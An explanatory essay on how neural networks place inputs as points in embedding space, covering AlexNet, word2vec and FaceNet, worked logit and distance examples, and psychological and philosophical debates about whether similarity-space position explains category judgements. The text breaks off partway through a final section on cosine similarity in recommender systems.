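# Embedding-space explanations of AI recognition: what a model's coordinates reveal about its category judgements

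## What it means for a model to place an object at a point

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "cat" or "car". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from labelled examples rather than set by a programmer. Partway along the chain, the network converts the photograph into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Researchers call this list an embedding and treat it as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Photographs of cats tend to land near one another in this space and away from photographs of cars, and the category depends on where the point lies.

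Saying that a network classified a photograph as a cat because it landed among the cats may not explain anything. The cat region is by definition the set of points for which the network's output is "cat", so the explanation nearly restates the classification. But a position also determines what else lies nearby and how far away the region's border is, and someone might be able to predict things from that. Deciding whether the position explains the classification takes some knowledge of where the coordinates come from and what the network does with them.

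### From pixels to a point

A digital image is a list of numbers, so it is already a point in a space before a network processes it. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) uses the example of a picture of 50 by 50 greyscale pixels, whose 2,500 brightness values make it one point in a 2,500-dimensional space. Cat photographs fill a region of that space whose complicated shape makes them hard to separate from other pictures. Shifting a cat slightly to the left changes a great many pixel values, so the picture's point can move a long way, while pictures of a cat and a coffee cup in front of the same wall may be close neighbours. The layers of a network rearrange the points until a simple border can separate the categories.

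Each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron, the basic unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In AlexNet, the network that started the current wave of image recognition in 2012, this function is max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could.

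*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, describes a network whose input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The input passes through five convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes its input from a small patch and neurons at different places share the same weights. Two layers of 4,096 neurons follow, with each neuron connected to every neuron in the layer before. The output of the second of these layers is the embedding, a point with 4,096 coordinates.

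The remaining step is the readout, which holds one list of weights for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. To score a category, it multiplies each coordinate by the matching weight and adds up the results. The sum is the category's logit, a raw score with no fixed scale. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

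*Lost in the Latent Space* (2026), a study of models that read computer code, describes a model as two functions, a feature extractor that maps the input to the embedding and a "tail classifier" that maps the embedding to the label. Where to divide them is partly a choice, since every layer outputs a list of numbers that could serve as coordinates. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "embedding" usually refers to the layers just before the output. The geometry is also easiest to use there, because the only computation left is a weighted sum, which gives straight borders between labels.

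### Parameters are not coordinates

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, which are set during training and then stay the same for every photograph. *Multi-Location Software Model Completion* (2026) uses the standard notation, y = f(x; θ), in which x is the input, y is the output and the vector θ contains the learnable parameters. The embedding has its own symbol, φ(x), because it depends on x. People sometimes say that a network recognises an object by its "parameter vector", which confuses the parameters with the embedding.

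A model's parameter vector is the list of all its parameters, which for AlexNet is 60 million numbers. The list is the same whether a photograph shows a cat or a car, so it cannot locate either one. The numbers that locate an object are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Retraining changes the parameters, so even a photograph the model has already processed gets new coordinates.

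AlexNet's training shows how different the two are in practice. It took five to six days and about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with the weights shifting all the while. Locating a photograph afterwards takes a single run. (Strictly, ten runs: for its headline results the Toronto group that built AlexNet cut ten overlapping or mirrored patches out of each test image and averaged the resulting probabilities, so that one photograph had ten points.)

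### A worked example

Nobody can draw 4,096 dimensions, so take an invented network with an embedding of two coordinates and a readout for three categories. Its layers turn a certain photograph into the point (1.5, 1.0). The readout vectors are (2, 1) for cat, (1, 2) for dog and (−2, −1) for car, and all biases are zero. The logits come out as follows:

- cat: 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 4.0
- dog: 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.0 = 3.5
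- car: −2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.0 = −4.0

Softmax exponentiates these to get about 54.6, 33.1 and 0.02, then divides each by their sum, 87.7. The resulting probabilities are 62% for cat, 38% for dog and 0.02% for car.

For any point (a, b), the cat logit is 2a + b and the dog logit is a + 2b. The two are equal only when a = b, so that diagonal line is the border between cat and dog. The cat logit is higher wherever a is greater than b. The gap between the logits is a − b, here 0.5, and the 62% depends almost entirely on that gap. The nearest point on the border is (1.25, 1.25), about 0.35 away.

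A vector gives a direction of movement through the space. Each step along (1, −1) adds 1 to the cat logit and subtracts 1 from the dog logit. A step along (1, 1) adds 3 to both and subtracts 3 from the car logit, so it moves the point away from the cars but doesn't affect the choice between cat and dog. Any name for (1, 1), such as the "animal" direction, would come from the person looking at the numbers and have no effect on the network's arithmetic.

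There are two common ways to measure how close two points are. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences between the coordinates, add them up, take the root. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two points as seen from the origin. It equals 1 when they lie in the same direction, 0 at a right angle and −1 in opposite directions, and it ignores how far out the points are. A similarity matrix is a table with such a number for every pair of inputs. Here is one, in Euclidean distances, for the photograph above (cat A) and three others:

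| | Cat A (1.5, 1.0) | Cat B (3.0, 2.0) | Dog (1.0, 2.0) | Car (−2.0, −1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0 | 1.80 | 1.12 | 4.03 |
| Cat B | 1.80 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.83 |
| Dog | 1.12 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Car | 4.03 | 5.83 | 4.24 | 0 |

Cat A's nearest neighbour in this table is the dog. Its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity is cat B (1.00, against 0.87 for the dog), because cat B lies in the same direction from the origin, twice as far out. The readout classifies both as cats and gives cat B the higher probability (73%), since doubling the coordinates doubles the gap between the logits. Whether cat A "resembles other cats" can therefore depend on the measure used, even though its classification stays the same.

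The class cloud of a category is the set of points that its examples occupy; papers also call it an object manifold or class manifold. Its centroid, or prototype, is the average of those points. If the cat cloud consists of cat A, cat B and a third photograph at (3.0, 0.0), its centroid is (2.5, 1.0). If the dog centroid is (1.0, 2.0), a new photograph at (1.3, 1.0) is closer to the dog centroid, at a distance of 1.04, than to the cat centroid, at 1.20. But its logits are 3.6 for cat and 3.3 for dog, so the network answers cat. An explanation based on the nearest prototype would wrongly predict dog, although it uses the same space and points as the readout. Saying that the answer depends on "where the point lies" therefore doesn't specify which geometric fact explains it. For a network of this kind, only the point's position relative to the readout's borders gives the right answer in every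 case.

A probe is a simple readout that a researcher trains after the network has been trained, with the network's parameters frozen, to find out what information the embedding contains. For instance, a researcher could look for a weighted sum of the two coordinates that distinguishes indoor photographs from outdoor ones. If it works on new photographs, the embedding contains that information, whether or not the cat-dog-car readout uses it.

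### How learned spaces came into use

The AlexNet paper contains an early and influential look at such a space. For each of five test images, it shows the six training images whose 4,096 coordinates lay closest by Euclidean distance. Dogs were matched with dogs and elephants with elephants, in a variety of poses, though the retrieved images were generally not close to the originals pixel by pixel. The training labels identified what each picture showed but not which pictures resembled each other, so the layout was a by-product of learning to classify. This evidence is only suggestive, since it is a display of examples, and the paper calls the evaluation qualitative. AlexNet also classified images using weighted sums rather than by looking up neighbours, which were examined only afterwards.

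A year later, word2vec, a method for learning word embeddings from large amounts of text, made the geometry famous. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks to predict a word from its neighbours in a sentence, or the neighbours from the word. They repeated an earlier finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands closest to "queen", and they built a test of 19,544 such analogy questions on topics from capital cities to verb tenses. Of four kinds of network trained on the same data, with 640 coordinates per word, the one that did best on questions of meaning got 55% of those right and 59% of the grammatical ones. These scores are high, given that the network had to find the exact word in a large vocabulary and a synonym counted as an error.

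Word2vec is also the exception to the rule about parameters and coordinates, which may be one reason people confuse them. Each word enters the network as a long list of zeros with a single 1, and multiplying that list by the first weight matrix copies one row of the matrix. That row is the word's embedding, so the embedding consists of parameters and is the same in every sentence. Such embeddings are called static, and as Google's *Embeddings*, a course page for programmers, points out, they have to represent all meanings of a word with a single point. A photograph that the network has never processed has no such row, so its coordinates can only be activations.

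When searching for the answer to an analogy, Mikolov and colleagues discarded the words in the question, so a question containing "king" could never return "king". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) traces several misconceptions about word embeddings to this choice. It also cites earlier work arguing that the analogies succeed more because of which words are neighbours than because of the subtraction and addition. The arithmetic result is real, but it supports the idea of meaningful directions less strongly than the famous example suggests.

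In FaceNet, the distance between two embeddings determines whether the faces are judged to be the same person. Earlier face-recognition networks learned to classify a fixed set of people, and engineers then used an intermediate layer, hoping it would work for people outside that set. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) trained the distances directly, using sets of three faces that consisted of an anchor, another picture of the same person, and a picture of someone else. Training pushed the network towards embeddings in which the squared distance from the anchor to the other person's face exceeds that from the anchor to the matching face by at least 0.2. The training data contained between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. Each face is represented by 128 coordinates, scaled so that every point lies at distance 1 from the origin, so squared distances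 run from 0 to 4.

To decide whether two photographs show the same person, FaceNet compares the squared distance between their points with a threshold. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard test, it reached 99.63% accuracy. The best threshold was 1.242 in nearly every split of the data, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees between the two points. FaceNet's developers trained it on images in threes partly because they thought an older method, which used pairs, would squeeze all pictures of one person onto a single point. They wanted each person's faces to be able to spread over a surface while staying clear of everyone else's.

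The geometric account literally describes how FaceNet works. The system compares the distance between two points with a cut-off, and has no readout with a list of names. Suppose it places two photographs of the same woman 1.3 apart, above the cut-off, and rejects the match. The distance explains the rejection in one sense, but it doesn't show whether the lighting, the angle of her head or a pair of glasses put the points so far apart. A true description of the mechanism can therefore leave out what someone asking "why?" would usually want to know.

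### Coordinates without a territory

A list of numbers can give an object's position in an embedding space, much as latitude and longitude give a place's position on Earth. Nearby places have similar coordinates. A category can be a region of the space, like a country on a map, with the readout setting the borders.

The comparison with a map breaks down at the axes. Geographers agreed on what latitude and longitude measure and where each begins, so anyone with an atlas can find Paris at 48.9° north, 2.4° east. Training produces the axes of a learned embedding, and they have no names or agreed meanings. Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean* compares the coordinates of word embeddings to positions in interstellar space, since they refer only to each other and not to any underlying territory. Olah likens trying to understand a network to reading a program with all the variable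 names removed. Google's course page gives the example of foods arranged by "sandwichness" and "dessertness", but notes that real dimensions are rarely that easy to understand.

Although we can check an image model's label against what the photograph shows, nothing outside the model fixes the axes of its embedding space. Google's page gives an example using food. Cereal and breakfast sausage probably lie close together in a model that sorts foods by time of day, but far apart in one that separates vegetarian food from the rest. The distance between Rome and Paris, by contrast, does not depend on what a map is for. Both arrangements of the foods can be right for their own tasks, so "similar" in an embedding space always means similar for the purposes of a particular training task.

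Different models also use different coordinate systems. Meta's open language model Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers per word, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288. Even when the lengths match, the first coordinate of one model has no particular connection with the first coordinate of another. As a result, a company that upgrades its face-recognition network cannot compare new embeddings with the ones it has stored. Schroff and colleagues addressed this problem by training the new network on groups of three that mixed old and new embeddings, which forced it to adopt the old network's layout.

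Researchers can therefore hope to interpret the pattern of distances and angles among the points, which *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the geometry of a space, more than the value of any one coordinate. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) draws much the same conclusion from a proof that rotating a model's embeddings need not change any of its predictions. The pattern can also mislead, since stretching an axis can change which points are neighbours while every judgement stays the same, and distances in hundreds of dimensions behave differently from distances on a map.

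### Three tests for an explanation

One test of whether a geometric account is more than a restatement is whether it identifies which change in the object would change the judgement. In the worked example, the label of the cat photograph at (1.5, 1.0) changes to "dog" once the point moves past (1.25, 1.25). But that describes a change in the coordinates, without identifying whether the ears, the fur or the sofa was responsible. To pass the test, an account has to connect something in the picture with a move across the border, and the label has to flip when somebody actually makes the change.

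We can also test the account by whether it predicts judgements that nobody has seen yet. Running the network on a new photograph and applying the readout to the embedding always gives the right answer, but only because this repeats the network's own computation. A real prediction has to use less information. For example, someone might notice that the cat and dog centroids are close together and the car centroid is far from both, and predict, before counting any errors, that the network will mistake cats for dogs more often than for cars.

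A separate question is whether people can use the explanation. A computer may make excellent forecasts from 4,096 coordinates that no human could work with, and a tidy map with coloured clusters may make people feel that they understand a model without helping them predict its answers. Researchers can test this by showing the explanation to some people but not others and comparing how well each group predicts what the model will do next.

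## The older debate: can position in a similarity space explain a category judgement?

Decades before AlexNet, psychologists used people's judgements to place objects at points in a space. They asked people how alike two colours were, for every pair in a set, or counted how often people mistook one for the other. They then used multidimensional scaling to search for an arrangement in which pairs judged alike lay close together and pairs judged different lay far apart, without having to say beforehand what the axes meant. But the distances in such a space come from the same judgements that someone may later use them to explain, so the danger of merely restating the data is, if anything, greater than with a network's embedding.

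The psychologist Roger Shepard, who helped to develop the method, reported in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987) that behaviour changes with distance in these spaces along a curve of much the same shape for all sorts of stimuli. If a pigeon has learned to peck at a yellow light, the probability that it also pecks at a light of another colour decays roughly exponentially with the distance between the two colours. If one step through the space halves the probability, two steps cut it to a quarter and three to an eighth. Shepard's version of the method did not build in this curve, because it used only the order of the similarities (red and orange are more alike than red and blue, say) and left open how steeply behaviour should change with distance.

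Shepard also found that the right distance measure depends on how people perceive the dimensions. Euclidean distance fits dimensions that people perceive as a whole, like the brightness and saturation of a colour. "City-block" distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension, works better when people can easily attend to one dimension at a time, as with size and tilt.

Shepard derived the curve from the problem an animal faces when it generalises. A bird eats a berry and finds it good. The good berries fill some region of the bird's space, but the bird doesn't know the region's size or where its edges lie. In one dimension, if the region is 10 units long and equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry, the chance that it also contains a berry 3 units away is 7 in 10. If the region is 4 units long, the chance is 1 in 4, and if it is 2 units long, the chance is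 zero. Averaging over the sizes the bird might expect gives a curve that drops quickly and then flattens out, close to an exponential for many assumptions about those sizes. (If the sizes s have the probability density s·e^(−s/m)/m², the result is exactly e^(−d/m) at distance d.) Shepard also suggested that evolution may have built this reasoning into animals, which is harder to check than the curve.

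### Adding up the examples

The law covers a step from one stimulus to another, whereas most categories have many known examples. Nosofsky (1986), in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification-Categorization Relationship*, handled this by addition. In his exemplar model, people store the examples they meet and compare a new object with all of them. For two categories A and B, the probability that someone puts object i in A is

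P(A | i) = S(i, A) / (S(i, A) + S(i, B)),

where S(i, A) is the sum of the object's similarities to the stored examples of A. Its similarity to a single example j is e^(−c·d(i, j)), which is Shepard's curve, with c setting how fast similarity falls off. For separable dimensions the distance is

d(i, j) = w₁·|x_i1 − x_j1| + w₂·|x_i2 − x_j2| + …

The w's are attention weights that add up to 1. (The full model also has terms for a preference for one label over another, and it allows other distances and fall-off curves.)

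The table compares a new animal with four remembered ones, each described by body size and snout length in made-up units. The new animal is at (3, 1), which means it is fairly large and has a short snout. With c set to 2, the table gives the new animal's similarity to each remembered animal for an observer who attends equally to both dimensions, and for one who puts 90% of the weight on size.

| Remembered animal | Size, snout | Similarity, equal attention | Similarity, 90% on size |
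|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (1, 1) | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| Cat 2 | (2, 1) | 0.368 | 0.165 |
| Dog 1 | (3, 3) | 0.135 | 0.670 |
| Dog 2 | (4, 3) | 0.050 | 0.111 |

With equal attention, the similarities to the cats add up to 0.503 and those to the dogs to 0.185, so the probability of "cat" is 73%. With attention mostly on size, the sums are 0.193 and 0.781, and the probability drops to 20%. The points have the same coordinates in both cases, so the coordinates explain the answer only together with the attention weights.

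The model is more than a redescription because Nosofsky took the coordinates from one task and used them to predict judgements in another. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* built a space for 16 stimuli from the errors people made when identifying them, then accurately predicted how people would sort the same stimuli in four categorisation tasks. The accuracy depended on letting attention change the similarities from task to task. When a modeller estimates the attention weights from the answers the model is supposed to predict, part of the prediction is a fit. Nosofsky's 1986 experiments gave some support to the idea that people distribute attention to categorise as well as they can. If this held generally, modellers could work out the weights in advance.

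The evidence also covers a narrower range of tasks than the word "category" suggests. Wills's *Models of Categorization* reviews formal models of this kind, focusing on adults sorting abstract visual forms when prior knowledge is unlikely to help much, which is a different sort of task from recognising a cat on a sofa.

### Tversky's objections

The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Tversky (1977) questioned in *Features of Similarity* whether human similarity judgements follow these rules. People would rather say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea. Jamaica is like Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and the Cuba of 1977 was like Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica was hardly like Russia. If similarity is closeness, the distances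 from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia add up to less than the distance from Jamaica to Russia, which violates the triangle inequality.

Tversky replaced points with sets of features. In his contrast model the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A only) − β·f(B only),

where f measures how much a set of features matters and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose that all features count equally and that North Korea and China have three in common, while one belongs only to North Korea and seven only to China. With θ = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, North Korea's similarity to China is 3 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 2.0, and China's to North Korea is 3 − 2.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. The asymmetry arises because α is larger than β: people attend more to the thing they are describing than to the thing they compare it with.

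Countries are awkward examples because people know so many different things about them, but the problem isn't limited to countries. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati used house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, each varying in two separable ways. People judged objects that differed in both ways to be more dissimilar than the triangle inequality allows given the two separate differences, assuming that distances along each dimension add up.

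Defenders of the geometric approach extended it. In 1978 the psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed that felt dissimilarity depends on distance plus a term for how crowded the neighbourhood of each object is. The predicted dissimilarity is asymmetric if the crowding around the two objects is weighted unequally. Direct tests gave the idea little support. Five experiments varied the crowding and found no effect, three using similarity ratings and two using errors in telling stimuli apart. A sixth, in which people had to identify each stimulus, did find an effect, but it may come from how people choose among responses rather than from similarity itself.

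A better reply to the Cuba example is that people's attention shifts. They put weight on geography when comparing Cuba with Jamaica, and on politics when comparing it with Russia. The triangle inequality holds under either set of weights and fails only when the weights change between comparisons. Nosofsky's results make such changes plausible. But the changes also make the space less informative, because each set of weights yields its own distances. As *Respects for Similarity* recounts, the psychologists Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that, for this reason, there is no single answer to how similar two objects are.

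Distances between a network's embeddings always obey both rules because of how distance is calculated. FaceNet cannot place face A closer to face B than B is to A, so training cannot make its distances reproduce an asymmetric human judgement. Tversky's point doesn't apply to a classifier's readout, though, because the readout takes weighted sums and never compares two objects.

### Named dimensions and convex regions

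Multidimensional scaling produces unnamed axes, whereas the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors started from named dimensions such as temperature, weight and pitch, many of which derive from the senses. He proposed "conceptual spaces" built from these dimensions, partly to provide the higher-level theory of representation that neural networks lacked. Dimensions that people perceive together form a domain. For example, the colour domain consists of hue (which runs in a circle), saturation and brightness. A property like red is a region of a single domain, while a concept like apple combines regions from several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how those regions are correlated.

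Gärdenfors held that natural properties are convex regions, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. This lets us predict new judgements as well as describe known ones, since someone who has met two examples of an unfamiliar colour word can predict that speakers will also use it for the shades in between. Assigning every point to its nearest prototype by Euclidean distance also produces convex regions.

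Hernández Conde points out in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that this derivation needs every prototype to count equally. Suppose a point counts as a robin only if it lies less than half as far from the robin prototype as from the bird prototype. The robins then fill a disc, and the region left for other birds has a hole in it, so it isn't convex. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* also defines two conditions weaker than convexity. Connected regions are all in one piece, and star-shaped regions have a central point with a straight path inside the region to every member.

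A more basic difficulty is that convexity depends on the choice of dimensions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Its region is not convex in a space of colour and time, but someone can devise other dimensions in which it is. Gärdenfors rules those dimensions out as unnatural, but his explanation then relies on the naturalness of the dimensions, not just on convexity.

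For an image classifier, convexity explains even less. A readout that computes logits as weighted sums always divides the embedding space into convex regions, because each region is where one logit is higher than all the others, and the boundary where two logits are equal is straight. A network that had memorised random labels would also have convex regions.

### What fixes the axes?

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the geometric idea to brains and neural networks and made it a theory of meaning. In his view, what a state represents depends on its position in activation space, whose coordinates are the activations of the network's units. He illustrated this with a space of faces drawn with three axes, though he thought at least twenty would be more realistic. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) found the view attractive because it would explain why different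 people's similarity judgements tend to agree, why people recognise a word faster after a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore had objected to this idea in a 1992 book. If two concepts are similar when they occupy similar positions in the same space, we need a way to tell when two people have the same space. Their spaces must at least have the same dimensions. But whether your dimension means the same as mine is the sort of question about meaning that the theory was supposed to answer.

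*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) illustrates the point with a space of faces. If the width of the nose is replaced with the weight of the face's owner, distances in the space no longer predict which faces look alike. Geometry also does not determine whether to locate apples in a space of colours or red in a space of fruits. One could insist that all dimensions are sensory, but Fodor and Lepore considered this a return to an implausible empiricism. One could also say that the red dimension gets its meaning from its causal connection with red things. But then the concept of a dog could get its meaning from a causal connection with dogs, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain that meaning.

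They also asked how much two people can disagree and still share a concept. Two people have the same beliefs about Nebraska, except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's similarity space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't define similarity between the two spaces.

### Comparing distances instead of axes

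Laakso and Cottrell, who published a fuller version of their reply in 2000, proposed comparing the distances between stimuli and ignoring the axes. They show the same m stimuli to two networks, record the hidden activations, and measure the Euclidean distance between every pair of stimuli in each network, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network. They then correlate the two lists of distances. The correlation is 1 when the distances in one network are an exact rescaling of those in the other, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces doesn't change the result, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

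They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The input was the light that each sample reflected at various wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell presented it in four ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species:

- "real": 12 numbers between 0 and 1
- "binary": the same 12 numbers written out as 96 zeros and ones
- "gaussian": each number spread over five units as a bump
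- "sequential": only the sample's serial number from 001 to 627, one digit per unit

The serial numbers carried some information about colour, because the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows. For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding correlated at more than 0.87, and networks across the real, binary and gaussian encodings at more than 0.8. Correlations for the sequential encoding were somewhat lower.

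The agreement across "species" is less striking because three of the four received similar inputs. Laakso and Cottrell were surprised to find that the real and gaussian inputs already correlated at almost 1 before any training, and that the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential inputs were nearly unrelated to the rest.

A second experiment varied the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units, with inputs encoded either as all 61 wavelength readings (real) or as serial numbers (sequential). Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among those with three to ten, the layouts of networks trained on the same encoding were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both encodings. These layouts did not simply copy the inputs, since they correlated with them at only 0.23 (real) and 0.33 (sequential). Between the two encodings, the hidden layers correlated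 at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was probably due to shorter training. Whatever the reason, networks trained on two substantially different encodings learned the same five labels but ended up with quite different layouts.

So the method refutes one claim from 1992, that positions in two spaces can be compared only if the spaces have the same dimensions. It also gives a numerical measure of how similar the spaces are. Neuroscientists now compare brains with models using much the same procedure, which takes its name from *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008).

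The number doesn't establish what any point means. To line up the two lists of distances, Laakso and Cottrell had to know which sample had produced which point, which they knew because they had shown both networks the same samples. The comparison therefore relied partly on a causal connection between samples and points, and Fodor and Lepore can ask again why that connection alone shouldn't determine what the points mean.

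A high correlation can also reflect nothing more than shared labels. If two networks each send every red to one point, every yellow to another and so on, with the five points equally far apart (which takes at least four hidden units), their distances correlate perfectly. A correlation over a whole set also reveals little about a single object. Each of the 627 samples takes part in 626 of the 196,251 distances, or 0.3%, so one sample could lie among the wrong colours in one of the networks and barely affect the correlation. Explaining why a network classified a particular photograph as a dog requires that photograph's position.

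In their 1999 reply, Fodor and Lepore objected that Churchland had confused two sorts of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, and those of a semantic space are properties like hardness or colour, so a method for matching brain states need not match meanings. They added that a brain state's place among other states doesn't determine even its function. A pattern in a few neurons might trigger flight in one brain but nothing in a larger brain that contains the same neurons with the same connections among them, because its effect also depends on how those neurons connect to the rest of the brain.

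For explaining category judgements, the point about function matters more than the one about meaning. A classifier's readout turns a position into a label, so replacing the readout would change the labels without changing any distances. The readout also determines which differences count, at least for the one judgement it makes. Churchland's theory left this open. Fodor and Lepore observe that a landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to a landscape without one. A network could place photographs of the two close together and still label only one of them "tiger", if the readout's boundary falls between them.

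## What changes and what survives when the coordinates change

Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could tell whether two people's concepts lie in the same space. A single network raises a similar problem, because an engineer can rearrange its embedding space without changing any of its answers.

The cat photograph from the worked example is at (1.5, 1.0). If we add two labelled photographs from an archive, a cat at (2, 1) and a dog at (1.2, 1.6), the new cat is 0.50 away and the dog 0.67. Someone might therefore say the network answered "cat" because the original photograph most resembles a known cat.

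Suppose the two coordinates are the outputs of units (neurons) that apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, x), as AlexNet's do. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this example leaves out the car photograph at (−2, −1). If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, its output becomes ten times as large for every photograph, because max(0, 10x) = 10 × max(0, x). If we then divide its outgoing weights by 10, the readout vectors become (0.2, 1) for cat, (0.1, 2) for dog and (−0.2, −1) for car, and every logit returns to its original value.

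| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph | (1.5, 1.0) | (15, 1.0) |
| Archived cat | (2, 1) | (20, 1) |
| Archived dog | (1.2, 1.6) | (12, 1.6) |
| Distance to archived cat | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Distance to archived dog | 0.67 | 3.06 |
| Logits for cat, dog, car | 4.0, 3.5, −4.0 | 4.0, 3.5, −4.0 |

The nearest archived photograph is now the dog, yet the network still gives "cat" a probability of 62%. The two networks produce identical outputs for every photograph. Cosine similarity happens to rank the cat first in both, but its value for the dog rises from 0.94 to 0.998. A system that treated anything above 0.95 as a match would accept the dog only in the rescaled network.

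Some facts about the position survive. The gap between the cat and dog logits is still 0.5, so the photograph stays on the same side of the border. Its distance from the border grows from 0.35 to 0.50, but every other point's distance grows by the same factor, so the order of the photographs from clearest cat to most doubtful stays the same. A straight line from the new photograph to the archived dog still crosses the border 56% of the way along.

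### Which facts survive which changes

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort geometric facts by which changes of coordinates leave them true. Affine changes, the most permissive, can stretch, shear, rotate, mirror and shift the space, as long as another affine change can undo them. Similarities can rotate, mirror and shift the space, and scale it by the same factor in all directions. Isometries can only rotate, mirror and shift it.

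| Permitted changes | What survives |
|---|---|
| Affine changes | which points lie on a straight line; how many dimensions a cloud of points spans; whether one line or plane lies inside another |
| Similarities | all of the above, plus angles between directions, ratios of distances and nearest neighbours |
| Isometries | all of the above, plus distances and the lengths of steps |

Convexity, which Gärdenfors proposed as the mark of a natural property, survives any affine change of coordinates. But an affine change such as stretching a single axis can alter the correlation between two lists of distances, which Laakso and Cottrell used to compare networks.

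A fact that survives more changes supports a stronger claim about the model, and researchers can't simply pick the row that suits them. If the architecture allows a change of weights that doesn't alter the function, anything that varies under that change is a property of the particular weights. In a layer of ReLU units, nearest neighbours are such a property.

Language models have a similar freedom in their attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others. These layers compute a "query" vector and a "key" vector for every word, and the result depends only on products of queries with keys. In standard attention, an engineer can therefore stretch all the keys and shrink the queries to match without changing the model's output. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another.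 KeyDiff may work well in practice, but it could delete the keys of different words under two sets of weights that compute the same function. The rescaling doesn't affect the main embedding that the model passes from layer to layer, so whether angles mean anything can depend on where in the model someone measures them.

### A step and a probe are different kinds of vector

A displacement is a step from one point to another, such as from the average dog point to the average cat point. A probe is a list of weights used to estimate a property from a point. Computers store both as lists of the same length, and researchers often compare them or use a probe's weights as a displacement.

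In the original two-coordinate network, (1, −1) can be either a step or a probe. As a step, it adds 1 to the first coordinate and subtracts 1 from the second. As a probe, it computes the first coordinate minus the second, which is the gap between the cat and dog logits. In the rescaled network, every first coordinate is ten times as large, so the same step is (10, −1). To compensate for the rescaling, the probe that computes the same gap is (0.1, −1). The step and the probe are therefore 79 degrees apart in the rescaled network, although they were identical in the original. Taking the step still raises the probe's reading by 2 in both networks.

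If a matrix A changes every point h into Ah, it also changes a step v into Av, but a probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its readings. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into steps that stays consistent under all such changes is the one that turns every probe into zero. To convert one into the other, a researcher must first choose how to measure angles and lengths. Even then, the converted vector's direction stays consistent only under similarities, and its length only under isometries. The distinction matters for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, because some studies draw their evidence for it from probes and others from steps.

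### Cosine similarities that training leaves open

This freedom can arise from training alone, without anyone altering the finished network. Recommender systems, which predict what films or products someone will choose, often give every user and every item an embedding and predict from the dot product of the two (multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results). Multiplying one coordinate of every user's embedding by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item's embedding by 10 changes the angles between items but not the predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that a common way of training such models does not fix the scale of any coordinate.

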